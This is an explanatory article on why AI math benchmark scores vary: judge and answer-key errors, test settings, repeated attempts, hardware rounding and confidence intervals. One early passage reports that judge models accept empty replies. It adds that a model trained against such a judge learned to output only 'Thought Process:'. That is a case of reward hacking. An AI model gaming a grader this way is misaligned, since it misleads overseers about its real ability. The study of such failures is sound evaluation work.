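A judge model can recognise that 45° is π/4 without a rule for that case, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judge model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model with a true accuracy of 96% would score 86.0% under the rules and 81.8% under the judge, and a model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 44.8% and 58.7%. This judge therefore overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones, and it halves the true gap between these two.

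Some judges accept replies that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which researchers submitted a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. Meta's Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time. Few models would send a lone colon in an ordinary test, but when researchers used such a judge to assign rewards during training, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

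Grading can be improved with little extra computation by applying the rules first and having the judge check only the answers they reject. The rules rarely accept a wrong answer, so the answers they accept need no second check, and the judge has far fewer chances to make a mistake. Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge trained specially for grading. The share of correct answers rejected fell from 4.9% to 0.4% on MATH and from 12.3% to 2.4% on Skywork-OR1. At least 98% of the accepted answers were still correct.

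### Omni-MATH under two judges

The most detailed study of how the choice of judge affects a math benchmark is *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, by Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026). Before grading anything, they revised the 4,428 problems of Omni-MATH. A PhD-level mathematician read every problem twice to check that it displayed properly, could be solved from the information given, and could sensibly be graded by comparing final answers. The revised version, Omni-MATH-2, has edits to 647 problems (14.6%) and warning tags on 247 (5.6%).

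The tags mark problems that don't suit this kind of grading. Of these, 115 require a proof, although the key may contain only something like "Proven". Another 61 came with a picture in the original contest, 54 require an estimate, and 25 can't be fixed, such as duplicates and empty entries. (A few problems have more than one tag.) On 28 of the picture problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that there wasn't enough information. One judge marked all 28 replies wrong and the other marked 27 wrong. On an estimation problem, GPT-5 answered 143,498 when the exact value was 130,348. That answer earns 18.44 points under the contest's own scoring rule, most of the points available, but the judge gave it zero.

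Ballon and colleagues left out the tagged problems and had five models answer the other 4,181. They graded every answer twice, once with Omni-Judge, a small model that the Omni-MATH team had trained for grading, and once with GPT-5 mini, a cheaper version of GPT-5. In the table, a negative difference means that Omni-Judge gave the lower score.

| Model | Graded by GPT-5 mini | Graded by Omni-Judge | Difference, in points | On the easiest quarter | On the hardest quarter |
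|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −6.5 | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | +0.1 | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −1.1 | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −5.5 | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −4.4 | −2.5 | −6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks third when Omni-Judge grades the answers and first when GPT-5 mini grades the same answers. The judges differed most on calculus, followed by algebra, perhaps because answers in those subjects are more often formulas than whole numbers.

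Ballon and colleagues conclude that the judges disagree more as the problems get harder. The pattern is clear for Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude. For GPT-5 and Kimi, Omni-Judge is the stricter judge on easy problems and the more lenient one on hard problems, so the two judges' overall scores nearly match.

That match is misleading. The judges' scores for GPT-5 are only 1.1 points apart, or about 44 answers, but the judges disagreed on 338. So Omni-Judge must have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If GPT-5 mini was right each time, Omni-Judge had an r of about 5% and a w of about 23% on GPT-5's answers. These errors mostly cancelled in GPT-5's score but not in Gemini's, where Omni-Judge must have rejected at least 7% of Gemini's right answers.

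To check which judge was right, two mathematicians reviewed 100 of the 338 disagreements between Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini. Excluding cases where the dataset was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of 84 (96.4%), usually because it failed to match two equal answers. This error rate applies only to disagreements. The judges agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers, and nobody checked those. The sample also covers only one of the five models.

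### An easy equivalence, a hard one and an incomplete key

Some of Omni-Judge's mistakes were elementary. In a problem about the height of a cone, the correct answer was 1/2 + √93/6 and the model answered (3 + √93)/6. These are equal because 1/2 is 3/6, but Omni-Judge rejected the model's answer.

Another case would give most people trouble. The problem is to arrange the numbers 1 to n in an order a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that makes the sum of min(aᵢ, 2i − 1) as small as possible, where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The key gives the answer as a sum:

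min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + min(n − 2, 5) + … + min(1, 2n − 1)

GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 4, the key gives 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and GPT-5's formula gives 20/3, which rounds up to 7. The two always agree because the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, … are smaller at first, and later the falling numbers n, n − 1, … are smaller. If n = 3m, the first m terms are odd numbers that add up to m², and the remaining terms run from 2m down to 1 and add up to m(2m + 1). The total is m² + 2m² + m = m(3m + 1), which equals n(n + 1)/3. Other values of n work similarly, with the rounding.

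Omni-Judge rejected the answer because it involved rounding up and the key didn't. GPT-5 mini worked through the algebra and accepted it. The mathematicians, with help from several language models, confirmed that GPT-5 mini was right.

In a third case the better judge, GPT-5 mini, made the mistake. The problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 answered that there are infinitely many pairs, namely all solutions of m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). The pair (9, 2) shows that the key is incomplete, since 81 + 4 = 85, 9 × 2 − 1 = 17, and 85 = 5 × 17. But GPT-5 mini had instructions to treat the key as correct, so it marked GPT-5's complete answer wrong for including pairs missing from the key. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, but it wrongly treated the two answers as the same because GPT-5's solutions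 included the four pairs in the key.

Of the 100 disagreements, 14 involved a fault in the dataset, and in 11 of those the answer key was wrong or incomplete. Such faults caused 9 of the 12 mistakes GPT-5 mini made in the whole sample. Ballon and colleagues had revised the problem statements but not the keys, so more errors in the keys probably remain.

### Does a benchmark saturate when the model outgrows the judge?

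Part of the claim in the title of Ballon and colleagues' paper holds up, because a poor judge can make two models look equal when they aren't, well before either gets near 100%. With Omni-Judge as the judge, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were 0.04 points apart, or about two answers in 4,181. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, they were 5.4 points apart.

But Omni-Judge didn't impose a common ceiling, since Kimi K2 Thinking scored 87.0% under the same judge and Gemini scored 83.4%. A judge also doesn't seem to need to be smarter than the model it grades. With the answer key, it only has to compare two answers, which is usually much easier than solving the problem. GPT-5 mini graded well even though it is a smaller version of one of the models it was grading. The judge that worked so well with Math-Verify had 1.5 billion parameters and was grading a model about twenty times its size. *Solving Inequality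 Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o mini, an even older small model, to grade final answers to olympiad-style inequality problems, and found near-perfect agreement with human markers on 80 examples. Omni-Judge made its mistake about the cone because it failed to add two fractions, which has little to do with how good Gemini is.

The claim is much stronger for judges that have no answer key, because they have to work out whether an answer is right. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, one such judge rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models it was grading got stronger.

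A benchmark with an answer key risks misgrading when the answers are too complicated for the judge to compare with the key. This depends as much on the format of the answers as on the strength of the model. On AIME, a model could be far better at math than any judge and still get a fair grade, because the judge only has to check whether two integers match.

### What better graders can repair

A stronger judge model fixes most failures to recognise equivalent answers, as GPT-5 mini did on Omni-MATH, but it doesn't correct errors in the answer key. The more closely a judge follows a wrong key, the more reliably it rejects the right answer. Testers could let the judge question the key, but it would then have to solve the problem itself, which brings back the problems of judging without a key. A sensible compromise is to have a strong model flag possible errors and people resolve them, as Epoch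 AI did in its 2026 review of FrontierMath.

Adding more judges helps less than one would hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for each pair whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or neither. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

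k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. These were judgements about language, where people disagree too, and the correlation may be different for mathematical answers. A second judge is still useful for finding answers that a person should read, which is how MathArena uses one. It just can't reveal the mistakes that both graders make.

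The best way to grade a question with many right answers is to run code. If the task is to construct an object with certain properties, a program can test for those properties directly instead of comparing the object with a stored answer. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics problems, grades constructions this way. The program can also have faults, so human reviewers check whether it tests every essential condition, rejects plausible but invalid objects, and accepts valid objects other than the one its authors had in mind.

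For FrontierMath, the model submits Python code that returns its answer. The prompt specifies what type of object the answer should be, and Epoch AI gives the code 30 seconds to return it. This removes nearly all the grading problems caused by boxes, full stops and dollar signs. But the grading program still compares the result with the answer the problem's author believed to be correct, so it did not protect against the errors that the 2026 review found.

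## Test settings and repeated attempts

A model can get several valid scores on the same test, even with sound questions and a perfect grader, because the score also depends on how the tester runs it. Scientific American reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam on its own, 38.6% with tools, and 44.4% in a version that runs several agents at once. That exam covers many subjects besides math, but people who run math tests have to make the same choices about tools and agents.

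### What the tester decides

Epoch AI publishes its FrontierMath settings, including the full prompt. The model can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time, with libraries for algebra, number theory and graphs. Nothing carries over between runs, so it must redefine its variables each time. The model has a hard limit of one million tokens per problem. Once it has used 660,000, its next message must be an answer, and it scores zero if it reaches the limit without answering. Epoch AI also advises the model to plan first and to check its answer before submitting.

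A different choice on any of these points could change the score. Access to code turns some contest problems into programming exercises. For example, a one-line program can count the whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by the sum of their digits, which takes a lot of careful casework by hand. AIME contestants can't use a calculator, so a model that runs code on AIME is taking an easier test than they did.

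A model's thinking budget is how much reasoning it may write before it answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of questions that most people find easy, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran the same models at several effort levels. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 95.6% at high effort, with about 6,600 tokens of thinking per question, and 90.9% at low effort, with 29 tokens. Gemini 4 Neon scored about 97% at both levels. A company can therefore move some models across the 95% line by changing only the effort setting.

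Other, less visible settings also affect scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) collects the AIME settings that developers of freely downloadable models used. Token limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768, and the number of attempts from 1 to 64. In the paper's own experiments, low token limits reduced scores because the models ran out of room before finishing. Models trained to follow instructions also did worse without the chat format they had learned.

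The choice of testing software affected one model's score but not another's. A small DeepSeek model scored 26.6% on AIME 2024 under both of two common packages, while s1.1 scored 22.2% under one and 17.7% under the other. The gap between the models roughly doubled, from 4.4 points to 8.9, although with only three runs each, some of the increase may be due to chance.

Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely one. At zero, it always picks the most likely word. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1 on nine small models and saw scores change by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give higher but less stable scores, so a tester who wants a repeatable result may have to accept a lower score.

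The software that passes messages to and from the model can matter even more, at least on long tasks. EconoTimes (2026) describes an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that let it carry its earlier reasoning from one request to the next. The higher-scoring run used the lower effort setting, so extra thinking can't explain the difference.

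A model's name may not identify which version was tested. Crouse (2025) reported a discrepancy over o3's score on FrontierMath in *OpenAI's o3*. *Nobody's Perfect* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle benchmark, called the public o3 "a different model" from the prerelease version it had tested. The foundation also said that every version OpenAI released was smaller than the one it tested.

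### The same settings on a different machine

At temperature zero a model should give the same reply every time, but it often doesn't because of rounding. Most models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Suppose a computer has to add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just over half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. The order of addition depends on the type of graphics chip, the number of chips, and how many questions the computer processes at once.

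Usually this changes nothing, but when two words are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a model choosing between "know" and "have". On one set-up "know" led 49.75% to 43.91%, and on another "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two solutions differed from that word on.

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the score (the typical distance of a run from the average) was 9.15 points on AIME 2024, or nearly three questions out of 30. On MATH-500 it was about 1 point, although over 90% of the replies differed at some point between combinations. Most of those replies must have received the same grade despite the differences.

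The variation on AIME disappeared with a more precise 32-bit format. That format doubles the memory and time needed, so few testers use it, and people who use a company's model over the internet usually can't choose the format. The practical alternative is to sample at a higher temperature and average many runs. For the same DeepSeek model in BF16, the averages on different machines had a standard deviation of 1.7 points when each average covered 16 runs and 0.4 points when each covered 64.

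### Gains that disappeared

Most of the variation between runs comes from intended randomness, not rounding. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and by up to 13 on AMC 2023, another American contest, with 40 questions. Scores vary much less on larger tests. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports standard deviations over eight runs below 5 points on AIME and below half a point on GSM8K.

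These are mostly results for small models that got many questions wrong. The score of a model that averages 97% on AIME can vary less, since it can rise by only 3 points, and to lose 10 the model would have to fail several questions it normally solves. Rankings can still change because the best models' scores are so close. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), the scores of different models over 30 runs overlapped so much that a single run of each could rank them in the wrong order.

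Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested several published methods for improving a small DeepSeek model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers during training. They used the same software for all of them and tuned the settings for each model. These are some of the average scores, in percent. The figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs (ten for each AIME and three for MATH-500).

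| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (1.5 billion parameters) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The developers of Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other tests, but these almost disappeared in the retest. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found no significant improvement from STILL-3 or from Light-R1, which started from a larger DeepSeek model and scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 52.3% for the original. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 but less on the newer exam, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpreted as a sign of overfitting to the older one. They considered only DeepScaleR's gains robust.

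The verdict on STILL-3 may be a little harsh. An average of ten runs varies less than a single run, so its 6-point lead on AIME 2024 could be partly real, but its lead on AIME 2025 was only 1.7 points.

A model's score also depends on chance in its training, which rerunning the test doesn't measure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeated the training of a 35-billion-parameter model with different seeds, and its accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or method they had been studying. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of research on this kind of instability, concludes that statistical tools for dealing with it exist but people use them unevenly.

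### Four ways to combine several attempts

A tester who runs each question several times has to combine the attempts into one score. Suppose the model makes n attempts at a question and gets c of them right.

The average is c/n. It estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and so testers also call it pass@1.

In a majority vote, the tester grades only the answer the model reached most often across its attempts at a problem. Labels such as "cons@64", short for consensus among 64 attempts, refer to this method.

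Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and is zero when k is larger than n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong.

All-k-right, which researchers write as pass^k, is the probability that every one of k attempts is right:

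all-k-right = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The four attempts at the kennel problem are 147, 147, 56 and 147, so the average score is 3/4. The majority vote is 147, which scores 1. Pass@4 is also 1, and all-4-right is 0. If five of six attempts are right, the average is 5/6, pass@4 is still 1, and all-4-right is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or one third.

Which measure is useful depends on what the user can check. Pass@k suits someone who can recognise a right answer, for example by using a program to verify it. Without such a check, a user with 64 different answers doesn't know which one to believe. A majority vote needs no check, but the user has to run all the attempts to get one answer. All-k-right suits people who want to rely on the model every time without checking its answers.

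### One model with three scores

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports three AIME 2025 scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model, working without tools. The model scored 91.8% on single attempts, 97.0% by majority vote of 512 attempts, and 99.9% when only the most confident tenth of the 512 voted, with more confident attempts given more weight. The researchers measured confidence by how sharply the model's probabilities concentrated on a few possible next words near the end of each solution.

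Voting works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model gets a question right in 40% of its attempts and every wrong answer is rarer than that, the right answer wins a large enough vote nearly every time. But if the model also makes one particular mistake in 50% of its attempts, that mistake wins instead, and voting lowers the score on that question from 40% to about zero.

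The first case seems more common on most contests. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), voting raised the smaller gpt-oss-20b from 78.9% to 90.0% on AIME 2025 and from 58.9% to 76.0% on the February 2026 HMMT. Such gains can take a lot of compute. Fu and colleagues calculate that raising another small model, Qwen3-8B, from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 took 511 extra attempts per question and 100 million extra tokens.

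The 99.9% is also high partly because it was selected from multiple results. Fu and colleagues tried several measures of confidence and two cut-offs, and most of the other combinations scored between 96.9% and 98.1%. On the 2025 HMMT, the combination that produced the 99.9% scored 88.9%, while a plain majority vote scored 92.9%.

All three AIME scores are correct, and any of them could be reported in a headline. Problems arise when a company compares one model's vote with another model's average. In February 2025 xAI (2025) announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 at cons@64, which takes the most common of 64 answers. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives its single-attempt score as 77.3%. The smaller Grok 3 mini scored 90.8% by vote and 82% on a single attempt. An OpenAI employee objected to comparing the votes with the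 86.6% that OpenAI's o3-mini had scored on MathArena, which averages four attempts. Both Grok models beat that figure only when scored by vote.

### What an average hides

Two models can both average 95% but differ greatly in reliability. Model A might have a 95% chance of getting each question right on every attempt, while Model B always solves the same 95% of the questions and never solves the rest. If the attempts are independent, Model A's chance of getting a given question right five times in a row is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

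| Measure | Model A (slips at random) | Model B (always fails the same questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 95% | 95% |
| Majority vote of 5 | at least 99.9% | 95% |
| Pass@5 | almost 100% | 95% |
| All-5-right | 77% | 95% |

A user can catch Model A's mistakes by asking again and comparing the answers. Asking Model B again doesn't help, because it will get the question wrong again, and if it gives the same wrong answer, the repetition looks like confirmation. But a user who knows which questions Model B can solve can trust it completely on those.

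The two kinds of failure can produce the same leaderboard score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 98.13% on the Vals AI board, with 9 wrong answers from eight attempts at each of the 60 AIME questions. If it failed one question all eight times and another once, it got 58 of the 60 questions (96.7%) right on every attempt. If it failed nine questions once each, it got 51 (85%) right on every attempt.

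### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google designed a benchmark around this difference. Its 544 questions are grouped into 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change the names, wording or pictures but keep the same kind of task. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The researchers gave 18 models six attempts at every question, without tools, and estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

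The five best models averaged 96% to 98% on single attempts but only 85.8% on this stricter measure.

| Model | Average | All 4 attempts right at one question | If every attempt had the same chance | All 16 right in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 87.8% | 83.4% |
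| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 83.5% | 80.5% |

The fourth column, "If every attempt had the same chance", is the average raised to the fourth power, the score a model like the imaginary Model A would get on four attempts at one question. The third column shows that all five models did much better than that, so they are closer to Model B. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, nearly always solved a question every time or failed it every time. Most of the fall in the last column comes from adding the variants. If a model reliably fails one version in a family, it gets no credit for the family, even if it solves the other three.

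Kelly and colleagues estimate that, across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six attempts and half from questions it sometimes got right. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failure had only one troublesome question, and failing it only weakly predicted failure on the others. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three caused few problems.

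Humanity's First Exam is only indirect evidence about math benchmarks, because it is not mainly a math test. Only 3 of its 136 families are about arithmetic and 5 about other mathematical ideas, while 79 include images. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points, made up 73% of the wrong answers. The best models did far better in the broad category that includes math, sorting and editing text. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 right in 98.3% of those families, and both Gemini 4 models in the table did so in 97.5%.

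Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had failed, so the results can't show how often a model fails ordinary questions. Individual human testers, working without a calculator, got only 90.8% of the original questions right, and the reviewers attributed every miss to human error.

### Do the remaining slips matter?

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that failures on simple questions have limited practical importance. Its author has a favourite GSM8K question that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong, although people get it wrong too. Some models suggest walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. The newsletter compares these lapses to human cognitive biases, which often come from answering without thinking carefully. The models' lapses are getting harder to find, and the author suspects that a model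 will usually notice and correct one that occurs during a larger task.

Kelly and colleagues take the opposite view, that a single basic mistake can derail a long task. Both positions are reasonable, because the outcome depends mostly on how many of its own mistakes a model can catch and repair. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the whole task without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If it then repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and it finishes with no uncorrected mistakes 96% of the time.

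There is some evidence that extra thinking helps models catch many of their slips in written math. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's thinking effort from high to low, its score for getting all 16 attempts right fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in the category that includes math. They attribute the benefit of extra thinking on such tasks to models catching slips as they work. The same change made little difference on visual questions (69.9% against 66.8%), where checking the algebra can't correct a misread diagram.

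Self-checking is also weakest against failures that a model repeats on every attempt. The platinum benchmarks study found several of these on easy questions in early 2025, such as the one about the pen in the coffee. If a model misunderstands a question the same way each time, it will probably repeat the mistake when it checks its answer, so it needs an outside check, such as running a program or asking a person. Epoch AI's argument is about larger tasks in which the model can notice that something has gone wrong. Humanity's First Exam doesn't test that, because it allows only one reply per question and no tools.

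## The margin of error on one score

Suppose a model answers 29 of 30 AIME questions correctly, all the questions are sound, and the grader makes no mistakes. The score of 96.7% still has a margin of error, because the exam could have had 30 different questions. A model that answers only 90% of such questions correctly would score 29 or 30 on about 18% of exams.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set of possible questions, a "super-population". The tester wants to know the model's accuracy on that larger set, and the published score estimates it.

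### Is the test a sample or the whole population?

One objection to treating the questions as a sample is that nobody drew them from a larger pool. The 2026 AIME has 30 questions, and anyone who repeats the test will use the same 30. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. It scores 50% on every run, so if the test is the whole population, the score has no chance error. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) also treats the benchmark as a finite population, and estimates a model's accuracy on the full set from its answers to some of the questions.

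Both quantities are legitimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls them benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

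Benchmark accuracy is the right quantity for claims about the test itself, such as "this model does better than that one on AIME 2026". A claim that a model is good at competition math, or will do well on next year's exam, needs generalized accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) argues that the specific questions are all that matters only in unusual cases, such as a driving test with published questions or an important open problem. AIME 2026 isn't one of these, since its answers are already known and few people need a model to solve its questions. Readers will usually take a company's advertised score above 95% as a claim about generalized accuracy.

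The weakness of this view is that the questions are only partly a random sample. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, used the most recent coding problems on a practice site, and admit that treating them as a random draw is an idealisation. Exam writers usually aim for a similar mix of easy and hard problems every year, which probably makes two exams more alike than two random samples would be. But a user's own problems may be quite unlike AIME questions, and no margin of error accounts for that difference.

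### The standard error

If a model gets a share p of all possible questions right, its result on one randomly chosen question is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of that result, meaning its average squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

For n independent questions the variances add up, so the number of right answers has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is the square root:

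standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The true accuracy, p, is unknown, so testers use the observed score in its place. The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If researchers repeated this with many samples of questions, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true accuracy. These are the results for a score of 95% with one attempt per question.

| Test | Questions | Standard error, in points | 95% confidence interval |
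|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 4.0 | 87.2% to 102.8% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 93.1% to 96.9% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.6 | 93.8% to 96.2% |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.3 | 94.4% to 95.6% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The standard error also depends on the score. On 30 questions, it is 9.1 points for a model that scores 50%, which is larger than for a model that scores 95%. Relative to the model's error rate, however, the uncertainty is greater at 95%. On GSM8K, the interval for the error rate at that score runs from 3.8% to 6.2%, and the upper figure is more than one and a half times the lower one.

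Published error bars are often narrower than these intervals. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI companies show error bars at all, the bars usually extend one standard error each way. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, and doubling its width gives roughly a 95% interval. Many charts aren't labeled to show which of the two they use.

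### What more attempts can and can't do

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts. One comes from differences between questions, since some are harder for the model than others. The other comes from randomness within a question, between one attempt and the next. If xᵢ is the model's chance of solving question i, and it makes K attempts at each question, then

variance of the score = (B + W/K) / n

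where B is the variance of the xᵢ across all possible questions and W is the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). With one attempt, B + W equals p(1 − p), which gives the formula above. More attempts shrink only W/K. The only way to reduce the contribution of B is to use more questions.

Miller works through a case where the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Attempting every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and attempting it four times cuts it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

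A model that averages 95% has a smaller variance, but how much extra attempts help still depends on how that variance is split between random slips and consistent failures on the same questions. The next table shows the two extremes from the previous section and two cases in between, each averaging 95% on a 30-question AIME. With a single run, the standard error is 4.0 points for all of them.

| Share of the variance from randomness within a question | Standard error after 64 runs, for AIME-type questions in general | Standard error after 64 runs, for these 30 questions only |
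|---|---|---|
| 100% (slips at random) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| 0% (always fails the same questions) | 4.0 | 0 |

The two middle rows are probably the most realistic. Wang found that models' chances of success on individual questions fit a distribution in which exactly half the variance comes from each source, although the better models tended to be more all-or-nothing. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on 99 coding problems with each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, which corresponds to the 25% row, and by 23% for the most variable one. They used a fairly low temperature, and a higher one would probably increase the share of variance from randomness within questions.

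Running AIME 64 times measures a model's performance on its 30 questions very precisely. But because there are only 30 questions, the standard error for AIME-type problems in general stays at around 3 points.

Tests with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between attempts at the same question and how much accuracy varies between questions. NIST reports that a group of models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between table questions. Repeated attempts would therefore reduce the margin of error more on the logic questions.

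Repeated answers to one question aren't independent draws from the larger set of questions, so Miller warns against pooling them. Counting 64 runs of 30 questions as n = 1,920 in the formula gives a standard error of 0.5 points, which is correct only for a model that makes errors at random. When Zhou and colleagues tested pooling with five runs per problem, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

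Pooling can still be a safe approximation for estimating how much a score varies between reruns of the same exam, because it never understates that variance. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), which averages 128 attempts per AIME question, divides the variance by the number of questions times the number of attempts to show how unstable an average of fewer attempts is.

The right method for new questions is to average the attempts at each question first, and then measure how much these averages vary. If sᵢ is the average for question i and s̄ is the overall score, then

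standard error = √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

The standard error depends on how the wrong answers are spread across questions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's AIME score of 98.13%, it is 1.7 points if 8 of its 9 wrong answers were to the same question, and 0.6 points if all 9 were to different questions.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. On a set of true-or-false questions, a model's chance of answering correctly might be spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always picks its more likely answer, so every chance above a half becomes 1 and every chance below a half becomes 0. This removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, and repeated attempts can no longer reduce it.

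### Questions that come in groups

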